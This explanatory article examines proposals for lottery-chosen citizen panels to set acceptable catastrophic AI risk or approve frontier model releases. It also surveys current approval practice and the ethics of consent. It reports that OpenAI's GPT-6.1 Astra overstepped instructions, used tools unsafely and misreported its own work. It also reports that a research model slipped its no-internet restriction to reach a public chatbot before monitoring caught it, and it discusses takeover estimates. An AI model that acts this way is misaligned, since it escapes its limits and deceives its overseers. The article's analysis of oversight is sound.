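# Citizen panels chosen by lot to set acceptable AI risk or approve frontier AI releases

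## How frontier AI releases are approved now, and what a citizen panel is

A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery from a population, who hear evidence, discuss it, and then decide or recommend. Governments have convened such panels on topics including climate policy, abortion law and nuclear waste. Some writers now propose using them to decide how much catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, or whether to approve the release of the most capable models. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm ranging from mass death to human extinction. The companies that build the models now make most of these decisions themselves, and governments have only begun to take part.

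A decision OpenAI made in September 2026 gives a fair idea of how frontier AI releases are approved now. The company had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that it had dropped the plan after internal testing. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had and had not done. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

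OpenAI built the model, tested it, set the standard and judged that the model had not met it. The decision was cautious and rare, and it was partly a judgement about values. Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." The new model was less likely to give up on hard tasks but more likely to overstep its instructions. A test can't settle how much overstepping to accept in exchange for more persistence. People outside the company would have borne part of the risk, but they had no say in the decision.

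### Models, releases and thresholds

GPT-6.1 Astra is a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it, often in stages. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, first gave its Mythos model to roughly 50 organisations in the spring of 2026 and announced in June that it would raise the number to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

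A company may keep using a model internally, which is called internal deployment, even after a decision not to release it. Jain said that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests a lower bar for models used only inside the company. But a model can do harm without being released. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training, which was supposed to work without internet access, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A panel with power only over releases would have had no say in that run.

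Limits on AI models can be set as risk thresholds or capability thresholds. A risk threshold is the probability of a specified harm above which an activity is not allowed. An invented example is a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a thousand people. Several older industries use thresholds of this kind. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a substitute, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate the probability of harm. A capability threshold is a specified ability of a model, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, that triggers safeguards or bars release.

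A capability threshold is an imperfect stand-in for acceptable risk. In early September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical", the highest level for cyber capability in the company's own scheme. OpenAI still released the model but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company shelved Astra's successor because of how it behaved. Both decisions may have been right, but neither followed from a threshold alone. Before a model is released, someone has to judge how likely misuse is, how well the safeguards will hold, and what benefit would justify the remaining danger.

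### Who decides today

Each large developer writes its own safety framework, listing the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it promises at each level. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI sets the limits itself, and in that version it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The public can read these frameworks and, when a model comes out, a "system card" that reports test results, often with little detail on how the company obtained them.

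Outside evaluators, people or organisations that test a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, check some of this work. The company decides which evaluators get access and for how long. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with Astra before the public release, but SecureBio got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

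Companies have recently begun to offer outside evaluators more access. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to be gentle, and some admit it. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, says she hears from them, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Even frank evaluators can only report what they find. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center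 for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argues that outside testers cannot change a company's conduct without other tools.

In the European Union, a law called the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this by demanding information, evaluating a model itself, requiring a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and imposing fines. But the Act contains no approval step before release and no figure for acceptable risk. A developer that follows the EU's voluntary code of practice sets its own level of acceptable risk and explains it to the Commission's AI Office. Much of that paperwork is never made public. According to NPR, the Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

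California similarly holds companies to their own written commitments. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it or face civil penalties, but leaves the framework's content to the company. In the autumn of 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, one on standards for "independent verification organizations" and one that creates a registry of evaluators.

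Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the newest federal arrangement, a White House accord of 29 September 2026. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and each company still decides what counts as safe enough.

### The review under Executive Order 14409

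The American government also examines some models before release, under section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. A group of agencies builds classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spy agency, determines which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", early users whom the company and the government select together. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Mondaq. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental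 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The NSA's threshold therefore determines which models the government examines, but the order sets no level of danger at which a release must stop. Its tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that evades human control, would not be reviewed unless it were also good at hacking.

Very little of this is public. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents. The tests and thresholds are secret by law, and the framework is unclassified but unpublished (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Most developers of open-source models had seen nothing, and by September a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for publication, according to *A secret AI review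 framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In late August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the review "voluntary" in name only. The events of the summer give this view some support. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that while officials were still drafting the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 to a restricted rollout for two weeks. A company that has watched this happen to a competitor may well feel obliged to accept an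 invitation from the NSA.

De Mooy accepts that governments may review such models before release and that some technical detail should stay secret. But she objects that outsiders cannot tell what makes a model covered, when the 30 days begin, what happens when they run out, how an organisation gets on the early-access list of about 100, or how a developer could appeal. She cites export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published the encryption strength or processor performance that triggers a licence requirement, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a related objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes independent assessment by research centres that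 already work for the Defense Department under security clearance, with the agencies making the final decision.

### Congress and California in December 2026

Two bills in Congress would change who decides on frontier AI releases. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the text and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of work in which AI systems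 help build their successors.

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closer to a true approval step. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a compulsory 30-day NSA review, extendable by another 30 days, that would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. A developer could generally deploy its model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway.

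Bills that Congress has not passed by early January must be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants much stricter rules, thinks a bill could get 60 Senate votes but that overriding Trump would be hard without weakening the rules. California may act sooner. Newsom gave a group of experts until November to recommend whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the developers of the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit.

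### Sortition and the citizen panel

All these arrangements divide the decision among companies, auditors and officials. A citizen panel would bring in people from outside these groups, chosen by lottery from a population, a method called sortition. Classical Athens filled its council and courts this way, and the most familiar form today is the trial jury.

Organisers usually start by writing to thousands of randomly chosen households to ask who would be willing to serve. The people who say yes are never quite typical of the population (they tend to have more schooling, for example), so the organisers hold a second draw, called a stratified lottery. In this draw, a computer randomly picks a group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. The members then spend several days reading briefing papers and hearing and questioning experts and advocates who disagree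 with one another. They deliberate in small groups, usually with a facilitator who tries to keep confident members from dominating. At the end they vote and write down their reasons.

An opinion poll leaves out nearly all of this. A Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026 found that roughly three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models, Jefferson Public Radio reports. But a respondent can favour testing without considering what result should stop a release, or what people would lose if the release were stopped.

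In 2019, six House of Commons committees commissioned one such panel, Climate Assembly UK, to advise on how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The organisers wrote to 30,000 households and drew 110 members from those who replied, matching them to the population on the usual traits and on how worried they were about climate change. The assembly met over six weekends in the first half of 2020, the later ones online because of the pandemic, and voted by secret ballot. Of the members assigned to discuss travel, 80% supported taxes that increase as people fly more often and further. Neither Parliament nor the government was required to follow the assembly's advice.

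## Proposals for citizen panels on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Writers began proposing citizen panels for AI in the spring of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Their proposals differ most in how much power the panels would have. A panel could set a risk threshold, approve or refuse individual releases, set the pace of development for the whole industry, or choose the values that models should follow. Most proposals give citizens only the power to choose values, which has the least to do with catastrophic risk.

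### Panels that would choose values

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus both told Congress that AI needed a government agency like the Food and Drug Administration. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, objected that neither man had mentioned the public. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, Andrew Sorota was a researcher at the philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister.

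An article in *Fortune* proposed a global assembly working alongside many local ones. The global assembly would agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development, and the local assemblies would turn this into policy for their own countries. The United Nations would commission the process, and specialists in AI and participatory democracy would design and run it with former members of citizens' assemblies. The article is short and doesn't specify the global assembly's size, timetable or legal force. A bill of rights might rule out some uses of AI, but developers couldn't use it to determine whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

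*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council with a narrower task and a much stronger means of enforcement. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, would have it choose among "constitutions", the documents that set out the values and priorities a developer trains its model to follow. The council would consist of 100 randomly selected Americans, representative of the country, serving two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would pick three constitutions from a pool of candidates, and the federal government would make adherence to one of the three a condition of its AI contracts. The candidates would come from AI developers, research organisations, and members of the public who gathered at least 100,000 signatures.

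A developer could ignore the council and give up its federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, which seems plausible for companies that sell a lot to the government but less so for others. He also thinks large firms and nonprofits would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

A bigger weakness is how much Frazier leaves to one federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would play a central part in compiling the briefing material, check the submissions for "undue risks", evaluate models trained on each constitution, and recall the council if AI capabilities outgrew the council's choices. Frazier stresses that CAISI would not select the constitutions. But its analysis would largely determine which of them looked safe, so officials would make most of the judgement about risk before the citizens chose among values.

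Landemore (2026), in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, would still prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly. But by August 2026 she had become more worried that there might not be enough years left for that, so she proposed a three-tier process.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their own models to ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from the technology, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Within months, the models would condense the answers into a draft constitution for AI, with regional breakdowns to keep real disagreements visible. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft online, with AI systems facilitating. In the third, every country would hold citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible. The results would go to a global assembly convened by the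 UN, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

The first tier reaches whoever uses the chatbots, so it involves no lottery. Landemore admits that this group may be unrepresentative and that its draft would have limited legitimacy. But she notes that men wrote the early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this exclusion without discarding the constitutions.

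Landemore also warns that the models could easily distort the answers they summarise. *The Economist* compared the apparent values of 25 frontier models with those of people surveyed in 88 countries, and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's and reflected less of the world's moral diversity. She suggests having several models debate the draft, to leave a record of their disagreements, but concedes that a few companies would control all of them. Those companies would then be summarising the public's instructions to themselves, and only the slow third tier offers a real check on that.

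No court could enforce the final text. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and activists cite but many signatories violate. She says a country or company that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. However, the governments best placed to impose those penalties are also competing in the AI race.

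### Panels that would regulate companies

The most detailed plan is a 38-page draft charter for an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA). The draft is unsigned, but Yale students probably wrote it in spring 2023. Its bibliography includes a lecture that Landemore gave at Yale that February, a journal link that runs through Yale's library, and web pages last accessed on 26 April 2023.

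AIRA's main body would be a General Assembly of 1,170 people, six from each of 195 countries. Organisers would use a map of population density to pick six random points in each country, and recruit one person at each. Members would meet in person for two weeks, seven hours a day. They would spend roughly the first week learning and the second deliberating, and adopt rules for AI companies by a two-thirds vote. A new group would replace them whenever the authority needed another session. Companies, universities and research institutes would nominate experts, who could join the discussion but not vote.

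A Governance Committee of 25 people would audit companies and fine those that broke the rules. The assembly would confirm the committee's members by a two-thirds vote. They would not be chosen by lot, because the draft treats enforcement as a job for people with expertise. Disputes with repeat offenders would go to a panel of three arbitrators. Courts in 172 countries can enforce arbitrators' awards under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty.

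Although this looks like the strongest legal force in any of the proposals, AIRA could punish only companies that had already submitted to it, because arbitration binds only those who have agreed to it. According to the draft, companies would volunteer because customers trust firms that follow outside rules, and because such rules would spare the companies hard ethical choices. But a developer that can write its own safety framework has little reason to volunteer.

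The draft also justifies the size of the assembly with the polling rule that 1,067 respondents give a margin of error of 3%. The rule assumes that everyone has an equal chance of selection. AIRA would give Tuvalu the same six seats as India, so the margin does not apply.

AIRA's subjects include data protection, cybersecurity, accessibility and smart cities. None of its articles deals with catastrophic harm, and companies would not need its approval before a release. Antoine Vergne, an advocate of citizens' assemblies, comes closer to this kind of oversight in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an undated essay responding to the series *The Intelligence Curse*. In that series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine warn that powerful people will stop investing in the rest of humanity once AI can do most work. Vergne proposes several citizen juries working in parallel, each on one part of the problem.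 One would handle "Safety Review", and others would cover the economic transition, rights and justice, and the global commons. Another would settle conflicts among them. An open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert brief, and members could use open-source AI assistants to translate evidence or find counterarguments.

The essay does not specify whether the safety jury could stop a release, how many people would sit on it, who would choose its experts or how long it would take. Vergne argues that panels can reconvene fast enough to keep up with AI, but his main example doesn't support this. The 150 members of France's climate convention needed seven long weekends to produce 149 proposals, while the American government's voluntary review of a frontier model lasts at most 30 days. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests a role that depends less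 on speed, in which an assembly would set limits for officials before an emergency and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately.

Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed replacing or supplementing OpenAI's appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world, as Landemore recalls in a piece for Democracy Without Borders (2024). Such an assembly could have real influence over releases, because a committee of OpenAI's board already oversees the company's safety decisions. The proposal would need no new regulator, but OpenAI would have to give up some control over itself.

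### A panel that would set the pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly and committed his company to embedded evaluation. Within hours Sam Altman agreed and made the same commitment. Eleven days later Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argued that the race would continue even if both men were sincere.

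Landemore and Tang describe a race among AI companies within a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials defend the domestic race by arguing that binding rules at home would let China win. Landemore and Tang conclude that ending the international race would remove the main excuse for the domestic one.

Landemore and Tang think the race to build frontier AI is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people take it for. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting, whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, named after a parable of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will go for the hare. In the AI version, the stag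 is a slowdown long enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can take by racing on alone.

Cooperation in a stag hunt depends heavily on trust, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a share of the stag is worth 2, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who waits for a stag that escapes gets nothing. With two hunters, a hunter who thinks the other will stay with probability *p* expects 2*p* from staying and 1 from chasing the hare, so staying is better if *p* is above ½. With six hunters, all five of the others must stay. If each stays independently with probability *p*, the condition becomes *p*⁵ > ½, so *p* must be above about 0.87. Therefore, if six companies all wanted a slowdown but each thought every rival only 80% likely to keep to it, the slowdown would still collapse.

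Landemore and Tang argue that players in a stag hunt need assurance that the others are holding back, but do not need a world government to force them to. That assurance requires verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". In a prisoner's dilemma, more trust would not help, because a player gains by defecting even when certain that the others will cooperate.

The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some of the verification by checking whether each company was keeping to its pace. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply. A finding that Anthropic had stayed within its own limits would give OpenAI little reason to slow down, and Beijing even less. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model needs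 extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. Two companies could therefore pass their own tests while taking very different risks.

Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Unlike evaluators, its members would not need the companies' goodwill. If the members set the pace, evaluators could also measure every company against the same limit. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, had already proposed a worldwide assembly as a counterweight to the race, with more emphasis on educating the public.

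The stag-hunt argument works only if each government prefers a shared slowdown to a lead. Landemore and Tang say they should, because a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". The Korea Times cites an estimate by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton of a 10 to 20% chance that advanced AI could end humanity within thirty years. A government that believed this would probably prefer the slowdown, but one that thought the risk was close to zero might prefer the lead. It would then face a prisoner's dilemma and keep racing even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, so a credible witness would not change its choice.

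It is also unclear why Washington and Beijing would both trust the assembly. Some members would have to come from each country, and their own government could put pressure on them after they returned home. The AIRA draft rejected separate national assemblies partly because of a similar concern, as it counted only 24 full democracies among 195 countries.

Ordinary citizens cannot inspect a data centre, so they would depend on evaluators, and the promises of access that Landemore and Tang cite come from two American companies. If a government were training a model in secret, the assembly would have no way of knowing. Assurance would have to come mostly from verification, and an independent assembly could then make the results easier to believe.

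### What governments and companies have tried

No government or company appears to have given a citizen panel the power to set a threshold for catastrophic AI risk, approve frontier releases or set the pace of development. Taiwan has probably come closest. After scammers used AI to impersonate Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in advertisements, the government sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers asking what it should do. Thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery picked 447 of them to reflect the country's population. They deliberated in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The panel proposed labeling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and slowing down services that refused to comply. According to Audrey Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, 85% of the panel agreed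 and a law passed with support from several parties.

The panel had real influence, but only on fraud, and legislators made the final decision. Tang has also said that Taiwan's digital ministry convenes an assembly for each category of AI risk, and that the participants draw up the "social licence" for that kind of AI to enter the country. If these assemblies could refuse a licence, they would have something close to power over releases. However, the claim rests on Tang's account, and Tang describes the participants as people harmed by that kind of AI, so they are not a random sample of the population.

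Companies have consulted the public mainly about values and product rules. Landemore's August essay lists several attempts. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas its outputs were less biased than the standard model's. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, written by a small internal team with help from the model and some outside experts. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of gathering public input. Meta organised online deliberation among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality, and later held two smaller forums on generative AI. Landemore takes these exercises as proof that consultation can work at scale. None of them gave participants the power to overrule the company, so they don't prove that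 companies will allow that.

Public campaigns have not got much further. A British petition asked the government to convene a national assembly on AI and enact all its recommendations. It closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. A more organised campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, published a white paper in July 2026 and calls for international AI governance to include community assemblies and global deliberation.

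The table compares the six main proposals.

| Proposal | Who takes part | What they decide | Force of the decision | Who supplies the evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA, probably spring 2023 | 1,170 people, six per country | Rules for AI companies | Fines and arbitration, for companies that submit to it | Experts whom companies, universities and institutes nominate | Two weeks per group |
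| Landemore and colleagues, June 2023 | A global assembly and local ones | Boundaries for AI, a bill of rights and local policies | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Vergne, undated | Several juries, size not specified | Safety review and other subjects | Not specified | Experts, with help from AI assistants | Not specified |
| Frazier, June 2026 | 100 Americans | Three constitutions for AI models | A condition of federal contracts | CAISI, with experts from government and industry | Three-month briefing, two-year term |
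| Landemore, August 2026 | AI users, then online groups, then national and global assemblies | What AI should do and never do | Moral and diplomatic pressure | AI models at first, then the participants' own arguments | Months for a first draft, years for the assemblies |
| Landemore and Tang, September 2026 | An assembly representing humanity's diversity | The pace of frontier AI development | Assurance between rivals, without coercion | Independent evaluators | Not known |

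## Whether imposing a catastrophic risk requires consent

Most of these proposals assume that the public should have a say, but few explain why. The usual reason is consent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He objected to who was making the decision as well as to the size of the risk, writing that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", as Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports.

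Spelled out, the argument from consent to a citizen panel has five steps:

1. Imposing a serious risk of death on people without their consent needs special justification.
2. Releasing some frontier models imposes such a risk.
3. Nobody can obtain the consent of every person at risk.
4. Authorisation by the people at risk is the best substitute.
5. A panel drawn by lot can give this authorisation better than developers, regulators or legislatures can.

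### Why driving is allowed

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that about 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or roughly one resident in 8,600. Some of the dead had never driven a car. If nobody could expose others to a risk of death without their consent, a single objector could stop all driving and flying, and even the neighbours' use of gas stoves. Any account of imposed risk therefore has to explain why driving is permissible, and that explanation largely determines what the account requires of an AI developer.

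The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick found this question especially hard because he held that people have rights that others may not violate even for a greater good. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he admits that theories of natural rights offer no principled way to say how probable a harm must be before the risk itself violates someone's rights. He compares three rules. Society could ban a risky act, allow it if the actor compensates anyone actually harmed, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone put at risk. He rejects a general ban because so many ordinary acts carry some risk that a society without them would hardly be free. In his view, driving can be allowed because drivers can pay for the harm they do, usually through insurance. He also argues that if society forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, it owes that person compensation for the disadvantage.

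An AI developer can do little to justify imposing a catastrophic risk by promising compensation. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million or more when they weigh new regulations. At that rate, a developer that caused a million deaths would owe about $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the American economy produces in a year. If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to receive compensation or pay it.

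Judith Jarvis Thomson's "Imposing Risks" (1985) deals with smaller cases. Someone who lights a gas stove to make coffee exposes the neighbours to a tiny chance of dying in an explosion, but does nothing wrong. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger is wrong even if the chamber is empty. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson rejects the idea that a right not to be harmed implies a right against every increase in the chance of that harm. Lighting the stove therefore requires no permission, but Thomson gives no probability at which permission becomes necessary.

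In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. His theory, contractualism, compares people's complaints one at a time, so small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a grave loss to one. This seems to forbid driving, since a pedestrian killed by a car has a much graver complaint than anyone who would otherwise have to walk. Scanlon answers that a principle need only require reasonable precautions, because a stricter one would confine everybody too much.

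Later contractualists argued about whether to judge a risk before or after people learn how it turned out for them. In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a lasting disability. Another gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of perfect health but otherwise fails, so about 1,000 children will die. Beforehand, every child has reason to prefer the second vaccine. Frick thinks this justifies choosing it, even though the children who die would have done better with the first. Driving passes the same test if nearly everyone can expect to gain more from a world with cars than they lose through the danger.

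An extinction risk removes part of this dispute. Cars benefit millions and kill a few, whereas AI would kill everyone, including those who had gained most from it. Each person can therefore weigh the benefits they hope for against the risk to their own life. But people will reach different answers. A 75-year-old with cancer might accept a 2% chance of extinction for a good chance of a cure, and a healthy parent of small children might not. Frick's test requires the prospect to be good for each of them, not just good on average.

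In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a presumptive right not to bear risks that others create. This right is overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving is a reciprocal arrangement of this kind, because drivers endanger one another and all of them get to travel. Frontier AI doesn't look much like this. A few companies create the risk and collect the revenue, but a catastrophe would also kill a farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot. The companies might answer that the farmer will benefit from new drugs too, but under Hansson's test they would have to show that this is likely and that the exchange is fair.

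The philosopher Douglas MacLean's "Risk and Consent" (1982) is about decisions that a government makes centrally for everyone. He says consent can be more or less direct. People may agree to a particular risk, agree to a procedure for deciding about risks, or only show through their other choices what they would probably accept. The less direct the consent, the more the justification depends on whether the decision was a good one. On this view, a government can build roads without asking every resident.

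In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), Kristin Shrader-Frechette calls for free and informed consent, but notes that people with enough money and education to give it usually refuse, while people who accept a hazard often do so because they are poor. Her main cases are hazards that industry or government places on particular communities, such as nuclear waste repositories, over which some countries have given these communities a veto. Her requirement therefore mostly doesn't apply to ordinary driving.

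None of these philosophers gives every person a veto over every risk. They permit driving because drivers can compensate for most of the harm they cause, each person's risk is small, and the people at risk share the benefits. Those reasons wouldn't justify imposing a sizeable chance of extinction. So imposing a serious risk of death needs special justification. Consent is one way to provide it, but a developer could also try to show that the risk was tiny or that everyone stood to gain.

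### What developers' own staff say about the odds

On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. At a constant rate, that is at least 1% a year, around 90 times an American's risk of dying on the road. His colleague Samuel Marks added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees tend to be the most worried, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

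The same day, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Together these imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years. He describes his estimates as subjective beliefs and doesn't claim to have a model that produces precise ones. The estimates are for loss of control, which isn't the same as extinction, although he writes that most people could die if it happened.

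In November he put the risk at perhaps 20% within a year. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as counting any outcome in which misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended) makes a normal life impossible, including through collateral damage. This is a broader outcome than September's, so the two figures can't be used to measure how much more worried he had become. He also put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). A panel that asked him for "the risk" could get 4%, 20% or 50%, depending on how it worded the question.

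Some experts think nobody should use such numbers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls them inherently unscientific because no one can confirm or refute them, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026), which cites an article in *The Guardian*. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the extinction arguments as science fiction that helps the companies recruit, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the talk was marketing ahead of the companies' stock market listings.

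The sceptics have good reason to distrust the precision of these figures. But an estimate that no one can check may be too low as well as too high, and Khlaaf's objection does not show that the risk is small. The people giving the estimates also know the systems well, and some of them have a lot to lose if the public believes them.

A bigger difficulty for the argument is that these estimates don't measure the risk of a release. Hubinger wrote in a follow-up that present models pose a low risk. He fears that systems that help build their own successors will lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. This could happen entirely inside a company, where a panel that only approves releases would have no say. Anthropic's assessment in August also rated the risk from its models as low, though with less confidence than before. The argument's second step is therefore unproven for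 the models on sale today, but may be true of later ones.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic refuses to give a single probability. According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he told CNN that the risk is very low if the industry takes the right path and could be above 10% if it takes the wrong one. A panel would need conditional estimates like these to know how much its decision would change the risk.

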